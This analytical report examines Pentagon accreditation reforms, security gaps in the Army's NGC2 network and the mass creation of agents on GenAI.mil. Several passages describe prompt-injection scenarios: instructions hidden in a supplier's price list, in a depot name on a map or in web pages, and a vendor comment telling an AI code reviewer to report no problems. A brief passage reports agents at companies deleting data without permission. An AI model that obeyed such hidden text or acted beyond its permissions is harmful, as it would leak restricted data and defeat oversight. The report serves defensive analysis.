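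Offices share accreditation files on something like a need-to-know basis, which makes the files hard to reuse. Some restriction is justified, because a file can list a system's weaknesses. But Carroll found that officials restrict files so tightly that colleagues may not know a reusable one exists, and the original authorizing official has to approve each access request by hand. Some offices mark blank templates as controlled unclassified information. Program managers often give up and upload the same documents again under another office's headings. Opening the templates and telling other officials which files exist would cut waiting without removing any checks.

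Carroll would go further and make reciprocity automatic for defined classes of systems. One ATO would allow a system onto every service's networks, except in listed cases such as nuclear command systems. This would cut some checking, because accreditation also covers the people and procedures around the software. The loss might be small for a firewall but larger for an agent, whose risks depend on the new unit's data. Carroll also wants AI systems to attack accredited software continuously to find weaknesses. This could make up for the lost checking if they tested the agent with the new unit's permissions.

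### The two reforms of 2025

Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, announced the Software Fast Track in April 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the program's AI tools would "radically shorten" a process that took months or years. A tool cuts waiting if it sorts a vendor's documents so that an official can read them sooner. If the official signs whatever the tool recommends, the tool also cuts checking, and the signed memo looks the same in both cases. Federal law reserves the acceptance of risk for the government, so not even the Barrier Removal Board could waive the official's decision, but the law does not ensure that the official reads the file.

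Arrington's main complaint was that an ATO describes software at one moment, although every patch changes it. This applies even more to agents, whose behaviour can change when somebody connects a new database, even if the code stays the same. But reviewing every small change by the old method is too slow. Wills (2026), in *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours*, describes an Army contact-tracing app that spent six months in security review in 2021 because of a one-line change.

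The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which the Pentagon released in September 2025, was meant to replace these snapshots. Under the older framework, officials choose from a catalog of more than 1,000 controls. Several hundred apply to most military systems, and some officials want all of those in place before launch. The construct puts critical controls first and relies on automation and continuous monitoring to keep systems secure after launch.

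Postponing some controls until after launch makes sense if those controls matter less or if developers really do add them later. But Carroll describes continuous monitoring, a formal requirement since 2014, as one of the least consistently executed parts of the process. In her drone example, the authorizing official insists on every control at the start, fearing that the program will add nothing once it has its ATO. The construct will save time before launch in any case, but unless monitoring improves, some of the postponed checks will never happen. Carroll thinks it is too early to judge the results.

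### *Accelerated Mission Software*

The Pentagon's next reform was an instruction on how to build and manage software, in force since September 8, 2026. In DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), Chief Information Officer Kirsten Davies tells developers to treat testing, security scans and compliance checks as "continuous activities, not final gates". That sounds like the end of security gates, but Davies keeps several of them:

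- Military organisations must verify that an AI system meets its performance benchmarks, and that they have dealt with its risks, before deployment.
- Government testers must still hold periodic, independent cyber tests, because automated evidence covers only part of what officials need to know.
- A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety.

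Shared evidence saves the most time. Software platforms must produce machine-readable records of their components, how developers built them and what the scans found. Authorizing officials "will accept this standard evidence to grant reciprocity", which the 2024 playbook encouraged and is now an order. Where two officials would have checked the same component for the same thing, this cuts only waiting. But the records describe the software more than the setting where it will be used next. An official who wants to know which of a unit's files an agent will open may need a further assessment, and a superior in a hurry could call it redundant.

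DoW also requires software sharing across the department to respect need-to-know restrictions. The instruction does not apply to software built with research or prototype money until it moves into acquisition or operational use. This exemption saves a lot of paperwork on experiments, but a prototype can hold real data before anyone calls it operational.

### Project Gatekeeper

The Army opened Project Gatekeeper to vendors on October 23, 2026. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, had written a memo the year before about an Army command network that could not limit who saw what. *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the Army planned to use AI to vet vendors' code in an isolated environment. Gatekeeper relies on more conventional automated tools until the AI models are added.

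Before Gatekeeper, a company usually needed a sponsor inside the Army to get its product reviewed. Chiulli said the Army did not have enough people to review every product, according to GovCIO Media's *Army is Launching AI-Powered, Commercial-Facing DevSecOps Platform*. Now a vendor with a Pentagon access card can submit code, even before bidding for a contract. The pipeline tests the code and lists what the vendor needs to fix. Code that passes moves to an IL5 environment, and the vendor can then offer the product within a secure part of the Army's network, according to Chiulli in *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper* (Harper, 2026).

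In *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, Mitchell (2026) quotes David Wright, chief architect at the Army's software center, as saying "The idea here is not to lessen the security requirements" but to make the process more accessible. The article also reports Chiulli's hope that companies will get a green check mark within minutes. Early feedback is useful because a vendor that learns of a flaw before bidding can fix it cheaply, and the Army gains a check at a stage where it often had none.

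It is harder to tell whether Gatekeeper also removes checks, because Army officials have not said publicly which of the old controls it covers or what score counts as a pass. The best available guide is an earlier pipeline from Army Cyber Command. Both are part of the Army's DevSecOps effort, which builds security tests into software development, but they may not run the same tests. The earlier pipeline's automated assessment takes about five minutes and produces a report that security officials use to make their decision. Wills reports that average approval time fell from seven months to two hours.

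In two hours, an official can read a report and ask the developer a few questions, but cannot interview the people who will run the system and compare its real configuration with its documents. The Army has lost very little if the old seven months were spent waiting for a brief paperwork review. But if they included interviews and inspections, officials have either dropped those checks or left them for a later review of the larger system.

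Wright's statement could be true in either case, because the Army can keep every requirement on its list while verifying fewer of them. Automation suits the routine requirements. Carroll writes that an application designed for a pre-secured platform can inherit more than 80 percent of its required controls, such as firewalls and login systems. The developer remains responsible for the other controls. For an agent, those would include most of the controls that matter for need to know, such as limits on the data it can reach and the actions it can take.

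How people interpret the green check mark also matters. Chiulli has called the process a "first initial vetting" but also said the mark shows that a product is "actively good enough for our networks". Lieutenant Colonel Brent Stone went further about the earlier pipeline, telling Wills that software with all green lights is trusted as secure enough for most Army systems "at any classification level". A unit that hears this may not see why its agent needs another review. Chiulli also wants the other services to accept Gatekeeper's results, which would spare vendors repeated tests but would extend any gap in its checks to every service.

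### What a code scan cannot establish about an agent

Security scanners look for known kinds of mistakes. Static analysis searches source code for dangerous patterns, such as a password left in a file. Other tools check the software's components against lists of known flaws, or feed the program malformed input to see whether it crashes. These tests find many serious problems, and a machine can run them more consistently than a tired assessor can.

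An agent can pass all of these checks and still be unsafe. Its own code may be only a few hundred lines that connect a language model to databases and tools, and most of its behaviour comes from the model, the permissions it has been given and the material it reads.

A scan cannot establish which records the agent will read. The supply agent could have the same code whether its grant covers one brigade's stock records or every unit's, and an administrator chooses the grant after the scan. The administrator could also widen the grant a month later without changing any code, so nothing would trigger the pipeline to run again.

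A scanner also cannot establish whose instructions an agent will follow. Ordinary programs keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as text. A scanner can confirm that a supplier's price list reaches the model, but not whether the model will follow an instruction hidden in the list. DoW requires software to prevent "injection", but lists it beside input validation and output encoding, so the word probably means an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form. Testing an agent against prompt injection means trying to trick it, and a good result covers only the tricks that the testers tried.

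The agent's use of its tools is just as hard to predict from code. If the supply agent can send email and place orders, a scan might show that the email tool encrypts messages and the ordering tool checks the user's login. Even if both tools work correctly, the agent could email the brigade's movement dates to a supplier, because the model chooses at run time which tool to use and what input to give it.

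The Army has a tool that comes closer to testing what an agent will read, whom it might obey and what it will do. The U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* (2026) describes ARGUS, a platform that stress-tests AI models by attacking them. An Army computer scientist presented it at the forum in June 2026. Attacking the model would help show whom an agent might obey. To learn what the agent will read and do, testers also need its real permissions and tools, or a faithful copy of them. A vendor that submits code before it has a contract cannot supply the permissions and tools that would come from the Army.

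Conventional reviewers are often no better at judging a model's behaviour. In Carroll's drone example, the assessor has never worked with AI and asks for documents that the engineers cannot produce because of how the model works. But a conventional review does require somebody to consider what the system is for, who will use it and which data it will hold. By asking those questions, even a reviewer who knows nothing about AI could discover that a system has been given broader permissions than it needs. If the Army accepts Gatekeeper's results in place of those questions, it will have removed a check that matters more for agents than for ordinary software.

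### Frontier models as reviewers

Chiulli expects to add AI models to Gatekeeper in early 2027, starting with OpenAI's. According to Mitchell, the Army says the models will strengthen existing security tools, combine reports and help decide which repairs come first. None of those tasks gives a model the final decision. Chiulli also told Harper that he does not want to spend money on models that repeat what ordinary scanners already do well.

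Used this way, models could add checks as well as shorten the wait. Carroll points out that few people know how to attack software and also understand the mission and the accreditation process. AI red teams could attack each system repeatedly and without warning, on a scale human experts cannot match. To test the supply agent, a model could play a hostile supplier, write thousands of price lists with hidden instructions, and record which ones worked. Code scans and conventional assessors do not currently do this.

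Carroll accepts that the models will make mistakes and that people may trust them too readily. The reviewing model has to read a vendor's code, including the programmers' comments, so a dishonest vendor could hide an instruction there to report no problems. The reviewer may also miss weaknesses that it shares with the agent, especially if both run on the same model. Army officials could measure these failures by planting known flaws in some submissions and counting how many the model missed. They could also have people re-examine a random sample of the code that passed.

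Confidentiality is also a concern, because a record of flaws in a company's code would be useful to an attacker. Chiulli plans to encourage vendors to use their own accounts with the AI providers, so that only the vendors can see the logs. The Pentagon has a stricter rule for its own code. Staff may enter it only into generative AI services that run on the department's systems and that officials have approved. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, sees that rule as a response to officials' fear of leaks.

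Carroll also suggests experimenting with "reciprocity agents", which would collect assessment reports from across the government and pass the findings to AI red teams. Such an agent could end much of the searching for files that makes reciprocity fail. It would also put information about many systems' weaknesses in one place, which she considers its main danger. She would test the idea only on low-impact, unclassified systems at first and permanently exclude nuclear command. Outside those limits, each office would have to decide how much of its list of flaws the agent may read.

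## An Army command network that could not limit who saw what

The Army was in a hurry to test Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a new battlefield network meant to show commanders data from soldiers, sensors and vehicles in one place. Gabriele Chiulli, the authorizing official for the prototype, reviewed its security about a year before the Army opened Project Gatekeeper. In an internal memo dated September 5, 2025, he wrote that the Army should treat the network as "very high risk" and reported that any authorized user could open everything on it.

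The memo predates both Hegseth's AI strategy and NSPM-11, so neither caused the problems. But the Pentagon was already pressing for speed. In March 2025 the defense secretary had named the software acquisition pathway as the preferred route for weapons software, according to *Army Modernization* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit. The pathway is a set of purchasing rules designed for rapid and repeated delivery.

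### Eight weeks from contract to live fire

On July 18, 2025, the Army announced a $99.6 million agreement with a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software. The team, which included Palantir and Microsoft, had 11 months to deliver an NGC2 prototype to the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. NGC2 has four layers: transport (radios and satellite links), infrastructure (computers and storage), data, and applications. The data layer matters most for restricting information to those who need to know it, because it takes information out of separate systems and makes it available to every application.

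An Army contracting official called the deal a "completely non-traditional, unbureaucratic way to equip Soldiers" in the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). The announcement repeatedly praises speed and never mentions access controls, but this is only weak evidence that the contract didn't require them.

Eight weeks after the award, the division used the prototype in a live-fire exercise, Ivy Sting 1. According to Anduril's account, carried in Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2*, soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions, and the targeting process ran on Anduril's Lattice Mesh and Palantir's Target Workbench from headquarters to the guns. Breaking Defense described the exercise as a very narrow test of whether fire missions could pass through the network, using a beta version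 of the artillery software.

The exercise took place in the week of September 15. Chiulli had signed his memo ten days earlier.

### What Chiulli found

"We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote, according to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*. He added that the Army could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. The specific findings were:

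- Any authorized user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance level or operational need.
- The system did not log users' actions, so a user could misuse classified information without leaving a record.
- The platform hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity code vulnerabilities. Three more, still under review, each had over 200 vulnerabilities that needed assessment.

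The first finding, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*, is that the NGC2 prototype lacked role-based access control, which limits users to what their jobs require. An artillery clerk could therefore have seen everything the division's commander could. This is worse than the loose permissions that Manning and Teixeira exploited, because the prototype apparently had no permissions to set.

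The vulnerability counts need more caution because code scanners flag many possible flaws that turn out to be harmless. The count of 200 flaws awaiting assessment therefore partly reflects unfinished work. The 25 high-severity flaws are more worrying, although nobody has said publicly whether an attacker could have reached them.

An attacker could have exploited these gaps together, getting in through a flawed application, reaching the rest of the network because access was not limited, and going unnoticed because there were no logs. Chiulli warned of an adversary gaining "persistent undetectable access".

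He was describing a likelihood and did not report that anyone had broken in. There is no public evidence of a breach of NGC2, then or since. But because logs were missing, the Army had little means of noticing a cleared user who read more than they should have, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be on another network.

Chiulli also suggested a cause, writing that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight or a process for doing it, as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

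### The same gaps with an agent as the user

Chiulli's published findings concern human users, and there is no sign that an AI agent had access to the September prototype. By November 2025, soldiers were using AI models on NGC2 to detect objects in live drone video, according to ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025). Models that label vehicles in a video are not agents, but Striveworks, the company behind them, told Breaking Defense in August 2026 that its AI layer would compress "hours of staff work into seconds", which is the kind of work that officials want agents to do. Elsewhere in the Army, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that a cyber task force has mapped out an entire protection team of agents.

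An administrator can restrict what the brigade's supply agent sees only if the network can enforce the restriction. The September prototype could not, so every agent would have had broad access. An agent asked for a fuel estimate might search every application for relevant information and, without anyone intending harm, copy a line from an intelligence report into a document for readers who are not cleared to see it. Giving the agent its own identity, as the Australian Signals Directorate advises, would not have limited what it read, because the platform let every authorized identity open everything.

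The lack of logs would also matter more with an AI agent. After a suspected leak, investigators can ask an officer what he read and check his answer against his colleagues' memories. A language model asked the same question may produce a plausible but wrong list, so investigators need a record made by the network. Without one, they would have to assume that the agent had read everything it could reach. The rules on derived documents also require the officer who signed the estimate to list its classified sources, which he could not do reliably without logs.

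Unassessed applications would be dangerous because an agent reads their text and uses their tools. An attacker could exploit a flaw in a mapping application to hide an instruction in the name of a depot. An agent that reads the map might obey the instruction and fetch records from the intelligence and logistics applications. The attacker would not need to know where the valuable records were, because the agent could search for them.

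### The replies, and what the Army fixed

Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. In a fuller statement quoted by Stocktwits, the company said it finds risks early and will "harden the system before fielding". According to TBPN Digest's *Palmer Luckey goes on offense against Reuters over Anduril/Palantir 'insecure prototype' story* (2025), Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, accused Reuters of leaving out that the early prototype was never meant for production, and alleged that a competitor had leaked the memo. Luckey is right that prototypes often lack features that a finished product needs, but who leaked the memo has no bearing on whether it was accurate.

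Palantir replied that "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." That can be true even if all of the memo's findings are correct. A vulnerability usually means a flaw in code, and a platform without such flaws can still show everything to every user if nobody has restricted access.

Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, did not dispute the findings. He said the Army had quickly helped the program office and the vendor triage the problems and "put mitigations in place", according to Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*. According to a summary in Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, he said the Army resolved most of the issues within days or weeks and one application still needed work. Officials said the mitigations allowed Ivy Sting 1 to go ahead without delay.

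A mitigation can reduce a risk without removing its cause. For a narrow artillery exercise, the Army could have admitted only a few users and loaded only data that all of them were allowed to see. That would have been sensible, but the platform would still have been unable to limit access. Officials have not said whether they did this or built the missing controls in ten days.

A remark from October 2025 suggests that the full controls took longer. At a media roundtable on NGC2, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the senior officer for Army networks, asked, "How do we get attribute-based access control?" Under that method, software decides each request by comparing facts about the user, such as clearance and unit, with labels on the data. Rey also asked how the Army would tag and label its data, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. Without labels,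 software cannot identify which fuel records reveal a unit's plans. Rey was describing a goal for the whole Army, so NGC2 may have had simpler limits by then.

There is more evidence of progress on applications. By August 2026, NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Joe Welch, who oversees the program, told reporters each one goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering the operational environment. During recent tests, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the platform's defenses alongside the exercises. All of this comes from Army officials quoted in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

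The same officials said that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning and had determined which vendors could join. Their account is hard to reconcile with Chiulli's finding that the prototype hosted applications the Army had not assessed. It may accurately describe the program since the memo.

The two gaps that matter most for need to know have had less public attention. The quarantine shows that the Army can now monitor how applications behave, which is an improvement, but it does not show that the network records which files each user opens or blocks files a user doesn't need. An agent that reads a file it has permission to read might not look unusual to a monitoring tool. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said vendors had redesigned the login so that soldiers in moving vehicles enter a password once and layered controls work in the background. This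 is a good design if those controls check each later request, but neither the Army nor an outside tester has published results showing that they do.

Outside scrutiny has mostly concerned funding, encryption, schedule and cost rather than limits on what users can see. The final defense bill for fiscal year 2026 withheld half of NGC2's funding until the Army gave Congress more information, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that lawmakers wanted detailed funding plans and proof that the NSA had certified the encryption. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the traffic but doesn't limit what authorized users can open. GAO recommended a better schedule and cost estimate. It also noted that, after an exercise in January and February 2026, the Army's test command still listed a review of system vulnerabilities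 among the subjects for future tests.

### The common data layer

On June 22, 2026, the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer for all of NGC2. Lockheed Martin had spent most of a year building a different version with the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. It will still equip that division, but on Anduril's data layer. Palantir remains Anduril's partner, and a third company, Raft, supplies registries and tools for converting data. The order falls under an agreement that lets the Army spend up to $20 billion with Anduril over ten years, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*.

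The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) says ten months of exercises informed the choice. A May exercise included simulated cyber and electromagnetic attacks based on real threats. The announcement does not mention the 2025 memo, access limits or logging. The simulated attacks could have tested access limits and logging if the attackers began with an ordinary soldier's account, but the Army has not said whether they did.

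A single data layer lets the Army label data and enforce access limits in one place instead of repeating the work for dozens of applications. But a mistake there would affect every division that uses the layer.

The Army then placed much larger orders. In October 2026 it awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend NGC2, beginning with I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific and must coordinate with allies. Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, also notes that III Armored Corps in Texas had begun to replace its older network with the basic layers of NGC2. A week later the Army awarded $93.6 million to nine companies for more applications, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four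 corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators in May that even five years was too long for the divisions and that equipping them should take two or three.

### Too fast, or caught in time

Critics of the program can cite Chiulli's own description of a rush. The Army had let outside applications onto the platform before assessing them, and it did not move the live-fire date when he reported that nobody could control who saw what. Officials kept praising speed afterwards. Zach Kramer of Anduril said in October 2025 that the company was not waiting for "some sort of perfect system", according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). A network for classified information needs a way to restrict who sees it, even if the system is imperfect in other ways.

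Supporters can reply that the review worked. An official with authority over the prototype examined it seven weeks after the award, wrote a blunt assessment and got a response before the first exercise. At that point NGC2 served one narrow purpose in one division. Danzig argued that safeguards in general are much cheaper to add before people depend on a system. Ellis similarly told Axios that building the whole ecosystem first and taking it apart for security scans afterwards "would take forever". The Government Accountability Office's 2021 findings on weapons contracts also suggest that a slow program does not guarantee security.

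The prototype probably lacked these controls because it was built quickly, though an early review is probably why the Army learned of the problem so soon. The supporters' case still depends on the Army having fixed the problem before it expanded the network. There is reasonable evidence that the Army improved its checks on applications. The only evidence of fixes to access limits and user logs is general assurances from Anduril and the Army, and the program has meanwhile grown from one division's artillery to two corps.

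Early review also needs someone who can object. Garciga said in April 2026 that the Army had concentrated network-level authorizations in about seven people, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). They can apply a consistent standard, but they have many systems to cover, and outside applications are arriving faster. One vendor, LMI, says it modified its software and deployed it on NGC2 at IL6, the level for Secret data, in weeks instead of months.

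The Army could resolve much of the remaining doubt with a simple test. Testers would log in as an ordinary soldier, then as an AI agent working for that soldier, and request records that neither needs. The Army could publish how often the network blocked these requests and whether it logged each attempt, without revealing anything about the records.

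## GenAI.mil: agents built by the hundred thousand under one authorization

Most of the agents the Pentagon has publicly counted do office work on unclassified networks, unlike NGC2, which is for soldiers in the field. These agents run on GenAI.mil, a portal through which staff use commercial AI models. The department opened it on December 9, 2025 with Google's Gemini and planned to reach almost the entire workforce, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). On March 10, 2026 it added Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets any of three million service members, civilians and contractors build an agent by describing it in ordinary language.

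Officials appear to have authorized the platform once and let users create agents inside it, which is how the Pentagon got more than 100,000 agents in five weeks. As a result, users, most of them untrained, make many of the decisions about what an agent reads and who else can use it.

### Users, agents and training

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in June 2026 that only 80,000 people in the department had been using AI before GenAI.mil launched. He blamed unclear rules and said "we just blew through that", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). On launch day, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on staff computers. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that colleagues had wondered whether they had been hacked.

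Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, called GenAI.mil's growth "organic", but staff were also under pressure to use it. According to Executive Gov, the Navy ordered all its commands to move to the platform by April 30, 2026. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said that the department had lost some very good people to a resignation program and that those who stayed were "pressurized to use it" (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*).

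The user figures are inconsistent. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that on September 22 Michael's deputy, James Mazol, said 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil at some point and about 500,000 used it nearly every day. Within two days of Mazol's statement, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than his total. The officials may have been counting different things.

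The most detailed count of agents is from mid-April 2026. An unnamed official told Breaking Defense that users had built over 103,000 agents and run more than 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one person using one agent once. That averages about eleven sessions per agent, but a popular agent can have thousands of sessions a week, so many of the others had probably run only once or twice. The total also averages roughly 220,000 sessions a week since the launch. The official put the current rate at 180,000 a week, so use may have been heaviest at the start.

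The latest official count is vaguer. On June 26, CDAO (2026) announced that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands of AI agents". Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, puts the number at more than half a million and says that Stanley, the CDAO's head, had expected users to build a handful. All of these counts are running totals, so they don't show how many agents are still in use.

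Training has lagged far behind. Stanley reported in May that more than 30,000 people had been trained. In June, Michael said that 50,000 had signed up and that there was still a waitlist. Even if all 50,000 finished the course, one in thirty users would be trained. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google and the CDAO also run regular training sessions and office hours. There is no public figure for how many agent builders have attended.

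### One authorization for every agent

Breaking Defense reports that the agents have an authorization to operate (ATO) at IL5, the level for sensitive unclassified data. Officials cannot have reviewed each agent in the usual way, because approving 103,000 agents in five weeks would have meant signing one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, seven days a week. The unnamed official said the authorization rests on a framework with "clear operational boundaries" and extends the department's existing security rules to AI. Most likely, reviewers approved the platform with certain limits, which the department has not published, and every agent built within those limits inherits the approval.

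Authorizing the platform once has an advantage, because the platform's limits apply to every agent built on it. If the platform cannot send email outside the department, no agent on it can either, however carelessly somebody built it. Reviewers can test such a limit thoroughly because there is only one platform, and they can also check how it stores data and confirms users' identities. But they cannot judge in advance whether a particular agent needs the files its builder will give it.

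Supporters could fairly point out that nobody issues an ATO for each spreadsheet. Michael made a similar comparison with web browsers, which staff can also misuse and the department governs by policy. The comparison works for many agents. Kelly's examples include agents that draft award submissions and meeting papers. If such an agent reads only its user's notes and returns a draft to that user, a separate security review would waste time.

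The benefits may also be large. Officials told Nextgov that one user at Navy Recruiting Command cut the time to build a personnel database from several years to three months (*Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*, 2026). But officials selected the examples they shared, and Fortune (2026) objects that the quality of the department's AI-assisted work is unproven. Still, requiring months of review for each agent would have prevented nearly all of this work, good and bad.

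Michael's comparison works less well as agents do more. A browser opens the page its user picked, but an agent can choose what to read next and may follow instructions hidden in that material. Kliger told Nextgov that GenAI.mil was changing from a chat interface into a platform that "can run tasks on its own", and an agent that does this is closer to new software than to a spreadsheet.

The Pentagon treats the underlying products much more cautiously. ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it joined the portal on August 31, 2026. The department announced Grok the same day, and both were cleared at IL5, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). ChatGPT came with custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users tailor to repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms. This gives users a second way to make their own tools,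 and officials have not said whether the rules for Agent Designer apply to it.

### What the public record shows about each agent

The official announcement, the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, promised agents that could "ingest various data sources, and be shared with teams for immediate deployment". It did not mention registration, review or what happens when teammates have different access. Later statements fill in only part of the picture:

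| Question | What officials have said | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Is each agent registered? | They can count agents, so the platform must keep some record of them | Whether the record gives each agent's owner, purpose and files |
| Does anyone review it? | A test team is working on how to evaluate AI workflows | Whether anybody checks an agent before its first use |
| Is its activity logged? | They can count sessions and prompts | Whether logs show which documents an agent opened, and for whom |
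| Does it expire? | No public statement | Whether unused agents are deleted, or lose access when their builder changes jobs |
| What can it read? | "Various data sources" | The full list, and whether it includes the War Data Platform |
| What can a colleague see through it? | Users can share agents with their teams | Whether the colleague gets the builder's access or only their own |

The department may well have these controls, since commercial software of this kind usually lets administrators keep logs and restrict sharing. But nobody outside the department can tell which settings it chose.

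The Navy came closest to creating a register of agents. In January 2026, it ordered its commands to report every current and planned generative AI capability to a task force within 15 days. But the order predated Agent Designer and covered capabilities rather than individual agents, so a command could have complied by listing GenAI.mil as a single item.

More is known about what the platform as a whole can read. It works with documents that users upload, searches the web and keeps users' chat histories, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). The CDAO is also adding a library of more than 50,000 defense policy documents, starting with Gemini. Policy documents are a sensible first choice because most staff are already allowed to read them. Web pages are riskier because anyone can write one and hide a prompt injection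 in it. The web feature is supposed to be secure, but officials have not described what protects an agent from the pages it reads.

Sharing an agent creates the most direct access problem. Suppose the brigade's logistics officer builds a supply agent on GenAI.mil, uploads some contracts and a roster with soldiers' home addresses, and shares the agent with fifty colleagues. If the agent checks each colleague's permissions, those who aren't allowed to open the roster will get answers that leave it out. If the agent instead gives every user access to the uploaded files, any of the fifty can ask where a soldier lives. The officer may not know which way the agent works, and would have no reason to think about it when sharing a tool that estimates fuel.

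Strictly, need to know applies to classified information. Controlled unclassified information has a looser test, which requires only a lawful government purpose. Most of the fifty colleagues would fail even that test for the roster. An agent can also produce material above IL5's upper limit without reading anything classified, because a compilation of unclassified facts about a deployment may itself be Secret. The user would have to notice that the draft had become too sensitive for its network.

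### Guardrails, and doubts about governing them all

Pentagon officials say they have plenty of safeguards. Malpass, of the CDAO, praised the test team's work measuring the safety and reliability of AI workflows. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense said IL5 authorization shows that the platform "meets rigorous security controls". A person is also supposed to review an agent's drafts before submitting them. Michael said the department had clearly written policies and guardrails in place, but added that there was "risk in everything".

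A technical limit can stop a user from uploading a roster, but a written policy only forbids it. A reviewer who checks a finished draft doesn't see the files the agent opened while producing it. Without seeing the platform's settings, it is hard to know how much of the protection depends on staff remembering the rules.

A Pentagon intelligence security official who was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents admitted that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. Governing all of them will be nearly impossible, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. The official may have meant agents across the department, not just those on GenAI.mil, but most of the publicly counted ones are there.

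Outside critics point to agents at companies that deleted data or took other drastic steps without permission. Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company and thinks people underestimate agents, told Defense One that the danger is a confident agent "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". Platform-wide limits could restrain the agents, but it is harder to confirm from public sources that their actions are logged and that a human is responsible for their decisions.

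No public report describes a leak through a GenAI.mil agent, and no published audit has looked for one. The DoW Office of Inspector General opened a follow-up evaluation of earlier AI recommendations in June 2026, but its *Project Announcement* (2026) does not mention GenAI.mil.

The answers will matter more when the models reach classified networks. Mazol said in September that the department would put frontier models on its Secret and Top Secret networks and into special access programs, which limit information to far fewer people than a clearance alone would. Michael had said in March that Google's agents would start on unclassified networks, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). If the department copies the GenAI.mil arrangement on those networks, carelessly sharing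 an agent could break the need-to-know rule.

This arrangement may change. Stanley said in September that the department was considering how to change its approach to integrating agents. But the problem he stressed was a shortage of computing power, and he wanted smaller models that cost less to run. Deleting idle agents would presumably help security too.

### Agents that scan for targets

The Pentagon is also building agents for operations. There are far fewer of these, but they can read more sensitive material or change the networks they run on.

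In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, one of Hegseth's seven priority projects, with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Its agents are meant to "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and give commanders options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department has not named the network the agents run on, but at least some almost certainly work on classified networks, because intelligence and operational systems are largely classified.

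The department emphasizes that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. Michael said the same month that people drew up target lists "independent of AI" and that AI could advise on when to strike. The two accounts are consistent if the agents only help plan attacks on targets that people have already chosen, but the department did not announce such a restriction.

Continuous scanning is hard to reconcile with the need-to-know principle. An analyst who asks for a report can name the task that requires it, but an agent that watches for anything important has no single task, so its purpose could justify access to every source. Agent Network may have many sources, since it builds on the Palantir technology behind the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites reporting that Maven drew on 179 data sources at Central Command in 2024.

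The network of many agents that Stanley describes could also help with security. Officials could let one agent read only ship movements and another only air defense reports, and have each pass on its findings but not its sources. The department has promised rigorous testing and oversight throughout development, but it has not said how it will divide access among the agents.

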